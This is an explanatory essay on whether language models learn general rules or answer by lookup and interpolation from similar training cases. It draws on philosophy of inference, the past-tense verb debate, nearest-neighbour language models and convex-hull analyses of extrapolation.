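# Do language models learn reasoning rules or interpolate? From lookup to inference

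## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Nobody programs it with grammar, geography or logic, yet it can answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about what the network has learned. Some think it can predict text well only by finding the general rules behind the text. Others think it interpolates, meaning that it answers a new question by blending the answers to similar cases in its training text.

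Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the puzzle in *Generalization or Hallucination?* with a man named Raul. Suppose a model's training text describes many people who live in Paris and speak French. The text also has one sentence saying that Raul lives in Paris but, as far as anybody knows, nothing about his languages. A user asks what Raul speaks, and the model answers "French". That is very likely correct, but the answer alone does not show how the model arrived at it.

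### Four routes to "French"

The model may simply have the answer stored. If its training text included the sentence "Raul speaks French", the model may be reproducing it, which is called lookup. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) points out that researchers can rarely rule out a similar passage behind an apparently new answer, because training collections are so large and opaque. Lookup cannot explain every answer, though, because for most long prompts a model has no stored continuation to return. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) estimates that a string of twenty words has less than a 0.1% chance of having been written before, unless it is a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate.

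A model that interpolates predicts Raul's language from the languages of similar people in its training text. That text describes Marie, Luc and several thousand other Parisians whose descriptions resemble Raul's, and the model combines their languages in a weighted average. If nine in ten of the most similar people speak French, the model ranks "French" highest. The network need not contain a stored answer about Raul or a general statement about cities and languages.

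Association relies on co-occurrence, the pattern of words appearing together. "Paris" and "French" often appear in descriptions of the same people, so training links the two words inside the network. "Paris" then raises the probability of "French" whatever name is in the sentence, without any comparison between Raul and other people. Huang and colleagues attribute the Raul answer to a link of this kind, and they find that such links form whether or not the two facts are related. If the Parisians in the training text also happen to code in Java, the same process yields "Raul codes in Java".

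Or the model may have a rule, such as that people usually speak the main language of the place where they live, and apply it to the fact about Raul. This is inference, because the premises support the conclusion. Philosophers dispute what it takes to have a rule. Here, "rule" means a general mapping that gives the right answer for every case in its scope, including cases unlike any in the training text.

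All four routes produce the same word for Raul, so we need other questions to tell them apart. These questions involve three people who are new to the model. Karim lives in Osaka. The training text contains the facts that Osaka is in Japan and that Japanese is the language of Japan, but nothing about what anybody in Osaka speaks. Ana moved from Lima to Paris last week. Noor speaks French, and the user asks where she lives.

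| Route | New city: what does Karim speak? | Exception: what does Ana speak? | Reversed question: where does Noor live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | No stored answer, so a guess | No stored answer, so a guess | No stored answer, so a guess |
| Interpolation | The language of whichever familiar city most resembles Osaka | French, unless the training text describes many new arrivals | A blend of French speakers' homes, quite possibly Paris |
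| Association | No direct tie to draw on, so a guess | French | Paris, if the tie works in both directions |
| Inference | Japanese | Spanish, if the rule allows for newcomers | No particular city follows |

Some of these cells are less certain than they look. Two associations in a row, from Osaka to Japan and from Japan to Japanese, would also give the right answer for Karim, and a narrow rule that covered only Paris would give no answer for him. A model that relies on association will get Ana's case wrong, but so will a model that applies the rule "whoever lives in Paris speaks French" without conditions. Applying a learned pattern where it does not hold is called overgeneralisation, and people who reason from rules do it too.

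The answers to some reversed questions do follow from the original fact. If Raul lives in Paris, then Paris has a resident named Raul. Huang and colleagues mention earlier work on the "reversal curse", the finding that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". This failure is a problem for the view that models infer from the facts they have learned, because both sentences state the same fact. It is what one would expect if models learned an association that works in only one direction.

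### How a model learns and answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are mostly words, parts of words and punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Pietsch 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*). After "Raul lives in Paris and speaks", a model might give "French" a probability of 0.9, "English" 0.04 and every other token a tiny amount. Software then picks one token, usually but not always a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

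The network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes on some function of the sum. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, most of them weights. Training leaves only these numbers behind, so the model has no file of sentences to open, and even lookup is a calculation that reproduces a stored text. Most current models are transformers, whose attention mechanism lets the network draw on whichever earlier tokens matter most. To predict Raul's language, for example, it can draw more on "Paris" than on "and".

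During training, the software hides a token, has the network predict it and measures the error. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which for a single prediction is L = −log q, where q is the probability the network gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for "French" gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Gradient descent then computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly that way. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples.

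The loss on a token depends only on the probability the network assigns to it. A memorised sentence, a blend of similar people and a general rule all earn the same loss if each gives "French" a probability of 0.9. If training favours one of them, the reason must be the other sentences the network has to predict, the network's design, or the way gradient descent adjusts the weights.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training on a huge and varied collection of text and the refinements that follow. One refinement is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Researchers use it to insert a new fact, such as Raul's address. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems, and penalises undesirable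 ones.

A model can also learn a task without any change to its weights. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) defines in-context learning as adapting to new tasks from examples in the prompt, the text that the user supplies. Given "Lima: Spanish. Osaka: Japanese. Cairo:", a model will probably continue with "Arabic", although nobody has told it that the list pairs cities with languages. Raul's address, by contrast, occurs only in the training text. The prompt contains only the question, so the model has to connect facts that the prompt doesn't supply. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

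Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, such as "Raul lives in Paris; Paris is in France; most people in France speak French". These steps are a chain of thought. They let a model break a problem into smaller parts, and Bengio and colleagues credit the method with large gains in mathematics and science. (Engineers also use the word "inference" for any running of a trained model, with or without reasoning. That sense is common in technical writing and has nothing to do with drawing conclusions from premises.)

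To find out what a model has learned beyond its training cases, researchers test it on cases held out of training. Raul is a held-out case if the experimenters leave the sentence about his French out of the training text and use it as a test. Accuracy on held-out cases sometimes stays low long after a network has memorised its training set and then climbs suddenly, which researchers call grokking. But a held-out case is more informative the further it is from the training cases. A model can guess Raul's language from a thousand other Parisians in the training text, but it can't infer Karim's from anyone else there.

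### Two views of what prediction produces

The case for rules starts from what prediction requires. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He argued that the statistics of text have causes, chiefly people with thoughts, feelings and habits, and that a network needs to capture those causes to compress the statistics. For example, a network could store the language of each Parisian separately, but a single regularity about Paris covers all of them in less space and extends to Raul without additional storage.

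Pietsch, a philosopher of science, makes the idea more exact. He holds that training is induction, the derivation of general relationships from particular cases. Specifically, he calls it variational induction, in which one varies the circumstances and observes whether the outcome changes. Across enough text, the name before "lives in Paris and speaks" varies while the next word remains "French", so the name makes no difference to the language. When the city varies, the language tends to vary too, so the city does make a difference. On this account, a model needs vast amounts of text from many contexts because only variation shows which circumstances affect the outcome, and the result is "more than mere interpolation".

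Pietsch's argument is conceptual. It rests on the training procedure and the architecture, and he does not measure what any particular model has learned. The "laws" he attributes to models are probabilistic, depend heavily on context and connect a sequence of tokens with the next token. Such laws fall some way short of rules that hold throughout their scope, and a defender of interpolation could accept much of this account.

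The AI researcher François Chollet is such a defender. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his weblog, Chollet calls language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset". A curve through temperature readings from January to June gives a decent estimate for a missing day in March but may give an absurd one for October. Chollet grants that a language model can be tremendously useful for known tasks that match its training text, but he denies that it can adapt to novelty.

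A forum post, *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, quotes a fuller version, in which models store small programs as well as facts and can interpolate between the programs too. Chollet thinks this still yields only local generalisation. He sees the need for enormous training sets as a sign that a model is useful only in areas its training text covers densely. Pietsch attributes the same need to the demands of induction, so the quantity of training text cannot settle which explanation is right. The poster doubts that there is a difference in kind here, and asks why a later model might not differ from an earlier one as a smart child differs from a mediocre one.

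Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, draws on his daily use of language models. In a podcast excerpted in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, he says they go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid" whenever his work takes him beyond their training data. This is hard to weigh because Howard does not count the times a model succeeded, and he infers from a model's failure that he has left its training data. He also softens the claim by saying that a model can go outside its data but will not do it well.

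Sutskever has since conceded part of this. Models "generalize dramatically worse than people", he said in a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique, and will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did very well after 100 hours. But Gray trained a small transformer that recovered a missing piece of a rule in a setting where standard methods of predicting from similarity provably give the wrong answer, so the architecture can do more than interpolate. Gray leaves open when anything similar happens in large models trained on ordinary text.

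### How far to trust a correct answer

Suppose a model correctly names the language of each of a hundred Parisians. If it looked the answers up, the result doesn't help predict whether it will be right about the next person. If it interpolated, it will probably be right about another Parisian but may be wrong about a resident of Osaka. If it relied on association, it will be right as long as living in Paris and speaking French go together, but wrong about Ana. If it learned a rule, a user can trust it on cases very different from those hundred, but only if they know where the rule stops applying.

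The same problem arises with the tests that developers use to judge whole models. Benchmark questions sometimes end up in the training text, which inflates the scores. Bengio and colleagues call this data contamination. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, and "jagged" abilities. For example, in 2025 some systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while leading systems still struggled to count the objects in an image. One would expect such uneven results from a model that interpolates over patchy training data, but also from one that has learned sound rules for some tasks and none for others.

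## What would count as having learned a rule

The working definition of a rule describes only a system's outputs. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about whether that is enough. Some also require a rule to be more compact than a list of its answers, and others require the system to reach its conclusions because the premises support them. A language model could meet one of these requirements and fail another, so it helps to consider them separately.

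### Right answers from a list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing Test by lookup alone. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many conversations can be typed. A large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

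The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might say, yet Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he understands chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

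The same goes for rules. Block's list gives a right answer for every case in its scope, which seems to satisfy the working definition except for its mention of cases unlike any seen. This machine has no such cases. To tell a rule from a list, we need either cases that the list leaves out or some knowledge of how the machine produces its answers.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build the list by saying that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he is disputing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

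For actual language models, though, the size of the list matters, because no network could store even a tiny fraction of it. Block also describes a smaller hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with a set of tricks. He takes the tricks from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It searched the user's sentence for words such as "father" and returned a stock reply to the most important one. A language model that combined stored answers with shortcuts would be a very large hybrid of this kind, and the number of possible conversations does not rule it out.

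### Many rules fit the same answers

Even a long run of right answers fits more than one rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". Something is grue if somebody examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two rules imply different colours for emeralds first examined in 2051.

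Saul Kripke's 1982 version is about arithmetic. He defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a woman has only ever added numbers below 57, all her answers fit both plus and quus. She is then asked for 68 + 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke asks what fact about her past makes it true that she meant plus all along. Saying that she was following an instruction such as "count both piles together" does not answer the question, because "count" could have a nonstandard meaning too.

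This problem also arises for people. Kripke's example is a human being, and Goodman's puzzle applies to anyone who learns from experience. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, note that such attacks on the notions of rule and similarity are general enough to threaten all of cognitive science. A child's answers also fit some variant of quus, so if that alone meant a language model had no rule for addition, no child would have one either.

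Further tests can eliminate particular rival rules. Asking for 68 + 57 eliminates Kripke's quus, but not a variant that differs from addition only above a million. In practice, learners' preference for some rules over others eliminates the rest. Researchers can study where a network's preference comes from. They can also run the network on millions of sums and alter its internal workings, which they can't do with a person.

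Suppose a network adds correctly up to eight digits and then fails. It may have the rule for addition but run out of capacity, or it may have a rule that covers only eight digits. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) offers a way to distinguish such cases in minds. A mistake is a performance error, and not part of the rule, if its cause lies in another system or at a lower level, such as the neurons. For example, if a person reasons normally except that a certain blow to the head makes them conclude that Bob Dylan is Jesus, the effect of the blow is not part of their logic. To apply this test to the network, researchers would have to find out what goes wrong at the ninth digit. They might find a working procedure that fails to keep track of position in long numbers, or no procedure at all.

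### Fewer facts than answers

One way to rule out Block's machine is to require that a system store far fewer facts than the number of answers it can give. For example, a table of sums for the numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. Column addition, the method taught in schools, works on one pair of digits at a time. Each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 from the column to the right, and gives a digit to write down and a new carry. Since there are 10 × 10 pairs of digits and two possible carries, column addition needs only 200 one-step facts.

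To add 47 and 38, for example, we need two of these facts. Seven and eight with no carry give 5, carry 1. Four and three with a carry give 8. The answer is 85. The saving grows quickly with the length of the numbers:

| Numbers to be added | Entries in a full table | One-step facts for column addition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 digits | 10,000 | 200 |
| Up to 3 digits | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Up to 6 digits | 1,000,000,000,000 | 200 |

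(Anyone who knows that the order of the numbers makes no difference can manage with 5,050 entries for the smallest table and 110 one-step facts, so the comparison comes out much the same.)

The 200 facts are useless without a procedure: line up the numbers, start at the right, pass the carry to the left, and stop when no columns or carries remain. Having a rule therefore still involves memorising some pieces, which Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) call "unit rules" in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. To work out 42 + 57, one has to know that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. If a model can give 99 only because it has seen that exact sum, the whole sum is the unit rule. Hu and colleagues count a model as reasoning by rule if it needs a finite number of unit rules and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. By this standard, they judged that the transformers they fine-tuned on arithmetic were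 working from cases.

The standard distinguishes lookup from reasoning by rule only when the possible cases far outnumber those that training could include. If the task is only to add two numbers up to 99, the full table has about 10,000 entries, which is a small training set, so lookup would count as reasoning by rule. The meaning of "reasonable size" can also stretch, since a training text of trillions of tokens has room for every sum of two three-digit numbers. With ten-digit numbers, there are about 10^20 sums, too many for a training set to include.

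A compact rule can also be the wrong one. "Whoever lives in Paris speaks French" is shorter than a rule that allows for newcomers such as Ana, but it is wrong about some of them. Other knowledge can't be compressed into a rule. The capital of France can't be worked out from the capitals of other countries, so a model that stores "Paris" hasn't failed to learn a rule.

Block considered a related repair, which defines intelligence as giving sensible replies without the search for them growing explosively. He answered that anyone who adds this condition has already conceded his main point, that the process matters. He also doubted that the condition was enough. A computer might simulate every particle in a philosopher's body and so type whatever the philosopher would type, without storing a list of conversations. Block thinks this computer would be calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy,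 though he admits that this view "takes some discussion".

### Conclusions drawn for a reason

Compactness does not distinguish inference from association, which differ in why one thought follows another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) starts with an example in which he wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. The reasoning takes no effort, but he is aware of it and it is something he does.

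Boghossian proposed the Taking Condition, under which a person infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. He thinks that without a condition like this, we could not distinguish inference from mental habit. He imagines a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, then thinks how much suffering there is in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the man's fun is not his reason for believing that there is suffering.

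Lewis Carroll had found a difficulty with conditions of this kind in 1895, in a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. In the rain example, the Tortoise accepts that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, but he won't accept that the streets are wet. Achilles asks him to grant that if both of those statements are true, then the streets are wet. The Tortoise accepts this as a third premise but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on without end. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just another belief, the thinker has to apply that belief too, and the same problem recurs.

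Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, replies that a thinker does not have to infer that the premises support the conclusion, because in basic cases the premises simply strike them as supporting it. Nor do they need a further inference to act on that impression, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left just hits it. In quick reasoning, the thinker tacitly takes the premises to support the conclusion, much as a practised user tacitly knows how to unlock a phone. Wright (2012) instead concludes from the regress that we should drop the taking condition. Smithies also rejects it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, arguing that it cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference.

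Boghossian excludes all machines from inference. He is interested in reasoning for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and when a computer goes wrong we blame its designers, builders or users. The same test excludes animals and the unconscious workings of human vision. He says he is stipulating which notion he cares about, so his verdict doesn't rest on any finding about neural networks and would apply even to a machine whose logic never failed. This is a reasonable way to study responsibility, but we can't use it to determine whether a model works out Karim's language from the facts about Osaka and Japan.

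Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe inference without the Taking Condition. They say that a logical rule is built into a mind if thoughts of a certain form reliably produce a thought of the matching form, unless something interferes. For example, if the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" is built into a mind, that mind will go from the two thoughts about rain to the thought about wet streets, and will do the same for any other P and Q. The thinker needs no belief about the rule, so Carroll's regress does not arise.

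They support this with experiments on people. In one, by Reverberi and colleagues, participants read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then "p" appeared for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that they did not consciously see it. This made them quicker to respond to "q". When the hidden item was "q", they were no quicker to respond to "p". If the sentence had simply led them to associate "p" with "q", each should have sped up their response to the other.

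Inferences and associations also change in different ways. A person who learns that bananas are really red, and that pranksters have been painting them yellow, will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But reasons don't weaken the association between bananas and yellow, which fades only after the person repeatedly sees bananas without yellow and yellow without bananas.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that going from "this apple is red" to "this apple is coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also has the thought that red things are coloured, and uses it. A mind might instead have a built-in routine that goes straight from the thought that it is raining to the thought that the streets are wet. They would call that routine a rule, but not a logical one, and so would not count the step as inference. On their account, a model infers that Raul speaks French only if it represents something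 like "people who live in Paris speak French" and applies a general logical step to it. They also assume that thoughts are made up of parts, as sentences are made up of words. Whether a language model's internal states have such parts is an open question, but experiments can address it.

Hahn and Chater set a stricter condition for following a rule. A representation of the rule must affect what the system does. A motorist who stops at a red light meets this condition because she stops on account of something she knows. The planets move as Newton's laws describe, but they don't meet it because no representation of those laws affects their motion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that a system follows a logical rule if its procedures have that rule built in, but Hahn and Chater deny that this is enough.

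Suppose training gave a network a working mechanism for column addition but no statement of the method in its weights. Hahn and Chater would say only that a rule can describe its behaviour. The looser standard seems more useful for the question of what models learn. A stored statement of the method would still need a mechanism to apply it, which is the Tortoise's point, and that mechanism determines whether the network gets the next sum right.

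### Rules and similarity

The other side of the dispute, interpolation, depends on similarity, and similarity is as hard to pin down as rules are. Hahn and Chater show how easily each can imitate the other. Take any rule R, and measure the distance D between two inputs x and y by whether the rule treats them alike:

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and D(x, y) = 1 otherwise.

A system that copies the answer of the case nearest by this measure will agree with the rule whenever one of its known cases has the right answer. Conversely, any method for calculating similarity is itself a rule. If these tricks are allowed, the two views of language models are equivalent.

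Hahn and Chater block them by looking at how a system compares a new case with what it has stored. Suppose it meets something large, brown and furry that barks. It might have stored "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog". This condition leaves out size and colour, so it is more abstract than the description of the animal, and it must be met exactly. Or the system might have stored many particular animals with all their features, and it gives the new one the label of the animal it most resembles. Here the stored item is as detailed as the new one, and the match can be partial. Since exactness and abstraction can vary independently, there are four combinations:

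| | Stored item as detailed as the new case | Stored item more abstract than the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Match must be exact | A bank of memorised cases | A rule |
| Match may be partial | Similarity to past cases | A prototype, or list of typical features, of which enough must be present |

The top left cell is lookup, and the bottom left is interpolation in the broad sense used so far. Mathematicians use the word in narrower senses.

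Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity along two dimensions. A rival view in psychology places them on a single scale, according to how many of an object's properties decide the answer. On this view, we use a rule to judge whether something is red, because we check only one property. Judging whether it is a telephone depends on overall similarity, since we weigh its size, its shape, whether it carries speech and many other properties. Many judgements fall in between and fit neither label.

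Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that this turns a consequence of using rules into a definition of them. People who apply a rule tend to ignore most properties of a thing. But someone could also sort new fruit only by how close its colour is to that of fruit they remember. They would be using a single property, but comparing cases rather than applying a rule.

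The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum argues that abstracting rules and comparing examples are both special cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs every hypothesis by its prior plausibility and by how well it predicts the examples. A number puzzle shows how this one process can look like two. Suppose somebody picks numbers at random from a hidden set between 1 and 100, and the learner sees 16. The set might be the even numbers, the powers of two, the squares or the numbers near 16. With so many hypotheses still plausible, the learner should take a weighted average of their predictions, which gives the highest probability to numbers that resemble 16 in several ways.

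Then the learner sees 8, 2 and 64. There are 7 powers of two in the range and 50 even numbers, so the chance of drawing these four numbers is (1/7)^4 if the set is the powers of two and (1/50)^4 if it is the even numbers. The first is about 2,600 times as large. Unless the learner strongly favored even numbers beforehand, the answers now look like those of someone who knows a rule, even though the method of learning hasn't changed. Tenenbaum adds that the distinction may still be useful for describing how a real learner approximates these calculations, even if it isn't fundamental.

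### The past tense of English verbs

Psychologists debated many of these issues in the 1980s, using English verbs as a test case. Young children who have been saying "went" often start to say "goed" as well. The traditional explanation was that they had learned a rule, add "-ed", and were applying it too widely. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to convert the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. A single set of weights produced both "jumped" and "went", with no separate part for the rule and no list of exceptions. They first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network then started giving regular endings to irregular verbs it had previously got right.

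In a long reply published in 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that the sudden flood of regular verbs had caused these errors, and that children experience no such flood. They also pointed to mistakes very unlike children's, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because the network received only sounds, it had no way to give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. Pinker and Prince held that speakers have a rule that applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like, and a separate memory for the irregular forms.

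"Goed" is wrong, but it is better evidence of a general pattern than "went", which a child could have memorised. A learner can therefore have a rule and still give wrong answers. "Membled" as the past tense of "mail" is evidence against a rule, because adding an ending would have left the rest of the word unchanged. Irregular verbs are not all isolated facts either. "Sing", "ring" and "drink" change in the same way, but "bring" and "think" do not, so similarity describes such families better than a rule with an exact condition.

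*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) partly answers the question of whether one network can handle both kinds of verb. It studies a version of the problem simple enough to solve mathematically. Each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a hidden rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. With probability ε, a coin flip decides the label, and the example stands for an isolated fact like "went". Without being told which labels are random, the learner must reproduce the coin-flip labels from training and also apply the hidden rule to new examples.

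Farné and colleagues found that a single learner with enough spare capacity can both learn a rule and memorize facts. However, the penalty on large weights that best recovers the rule often makes the learner forget some of the facts. In their experiments with images, deeper networks that formed their own representations largely avoided this trade-off. The result removes one argument for two mechanisms, since the same weights can handle both regular and irregular cases. It doesn't vindicate Rumelhart and McClelland, though, because the new examples come from the same random source as the training examples, and Pinker and Prince cared about verbs that sound unlike any the learner has heard.

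### What can be tested on a language model

Right answers are the easiest thing to check, but they are weak evidence of a rule unless there are more possible cases than the network could store, or the experimenters know that training included nothing similar. Compactness is harder to check directly, because nobody can list the unit rules in a network with billions of weights, but it can be tested indirectly by leaving sums out of training. A model that relies on 200 one-step facts and a procedure should add equally well whichever sums are left out, provided that the remaining ones cover those facts, while a model that relies on neighbouring sums should get worse when the neighbours are missing.

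Researchers can test whether a model's conclusion depends on its premises, but no experiment can show that the model takes those premises to support the conclusion in Boghossian's full sense, which involves responsibility. If they train one copy of a model on text that places Osaka in Japan and another on text that places it in Brazil, the answer about Karim should change from Japanese to Portuguese. A chain of associations might also pass this test, so they would want to repeat it with invented places and languages, and to look inside the network for the step that connects the two facts.

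Results of this kind vary by degree, so they fit well on a single scale from interpolation to rules. A model may come close to a rule for short sums and fall back on similar cases for long ones, and researchers can measure this without first agreeing on what a rule is. But the scale doesn't show why a model got its score. Two models might each get 90% of two-digit sums right, one by carrying out column addition but sometimes dropping a carry, and the other by having memorised nine sums in ten. The first would make its mistakes on sums that involve carrying, and the second on sums that its training omitted. If both then had to add five-digit numbers, the first would still get many of them right, while the second would have no memorised answers to use.

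## Lookup and interpolation: answering from stored and similar cases

Block's machine stored whole conversations, which no language model could do. But a language model can store every position in its training text and look up the ones most similar to the user's prompt. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built such a system in *Generalization through Memorization*. It bases its answers partly on these similar cases, which anyone can inspect.

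### A language model with its cases on file

Khandelwal and colleagues took an ordinary transformer trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and ran it over the same text once more. At each position they saved a key, which is the list of 1,024 numbers the network uses to represent the text so far, and a value, which is the word that came next. This gave them a file of 103 million entries.

When a prompt x arrives, the network turns it into its own list of 1,024 numbers. The software then finds the stored keys nearest to that list and lets each one vote for its word. A vote counts for exp(−d), where d is the squared distance between the stored key and the prompt's list, so near entries count for much more than distant ones. The probability of a word y is its share of the votes:

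p_kNN(y | x) = (sum of exp(−d) over neighbours whose next word is y) ÷ (sum of exp(−d) over all neighbours)

Suppose the prompt is "Raul lives in Paris and speaks" and the software finds just three neighbours, with these invented distances:

| Stored text | Next word | d | exp(−d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie lives in Paris and speaks | French | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| Luc grew up in Paris and speaks | French | 1.0 | 0.368 |
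| Inés works in Paris and speaks | Spanish | 1.5 | 0.223 |

The votes add up to 1.198. "French" gets 0.975 of that, a probability of 0.81, and "Spanish" gets 0.19. The system then mixes these probabilities with the transformer's own prediction:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

On Wikipedia text, λ = 0.25 worked best. If the transformer alone gives "French" a probability of 0.60 and "Spanish" 0.04, the mixture gives them 0.65 and 0.08.

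A word gets votes only if it follows at least one of the neighbours. If the nearest entries to a prompt about Karim describe people in Paris and Lima, "Japanese" gets no votes. The file also contains the facts about Osaka and Japan, but the voting doesn't connect them.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit of the file of stored cases in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The file reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 on held-out Wikipedia text. They also trained a transformer on 100 million tokens and gave it a file of about 3 billion. It reached 13.73, which was better than the 15.17 reached by a transformer trained on all 3 billion tokens without a file.

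The file helped most with names, facts and sentences that closely matched one in the training text. For example, one test passage described a New Zealand rugby team's tour of 1888–89 and its impact on the "development" of the sport. The transformer gave that word a probability of 0.124. The neighbours gave it 0.998, almost all of it from one stored sentence about the same tour, which is close to lookup. In a passage about the ageing of a mushroom, the votes were spread over descriptions of other mushrooms, and the best entry got only 0.031. The same formula can therefore produce anything from lookup to a broad blend, depending on the distances to the stored entries.

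A large part of answering from similar cases is measuring how similar they are. Any English speaker knows that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have the same continuations, even if they can't name any of his books. The network has to learn to place such phrases close together. When Khandelwal and colleagues instead added a model that matched only the last few words, perplexity improved by only 0.2.

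They also trained a transformer without dropout, which discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. This transformer learned to predict its training text perfectly, but mixing its predictions with the original model's improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the file on the same text. They conjecture that a transformer is very good at learning which contexts are alike, but gets worse at it when it has to memorise everything in its weights. The file was added to the transformer, so its success doesn't show that a transformer on its own compares prompts with stored text.

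### Fitting the data and staying inside it

So far, "interpolation" has meant blending the answers to similar cases. In learning theory, it often means only that a model fits every training point, as the transformer without dropout did. That transformer's perplexity on held-out text was 28.59, against 17.96 for the ordinary one. We can infer little about how a model works from the fact that it fits every training point, because a lookup table and a correct rule would both do so if the training set had no errors.

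*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation geometrically. A case described by d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. The convex hull of the training cases is the smallest region that contains all of them and the straight line between any two points in the region. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the training cases. A new case counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if outside.

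In many dimensions, a new point rarely lies inside the convex hull of the training points. The outermost 1% of the radius contains only 2% of a disc's area but 63% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. A new point is therefore likely to be more extreme than all the training points in some direction. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. This threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100.

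Real images don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections. A trained network represented each image by 512 numbers, and they randomly selected some of these for the test. With 10 numbers, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, 14% of the handwritten digits and at most 1% of the photographs lay inside it. Since such networks classify these images well, lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure.

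*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that complex data require extrapolation in this sense even when the training and test cases come from the same source. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

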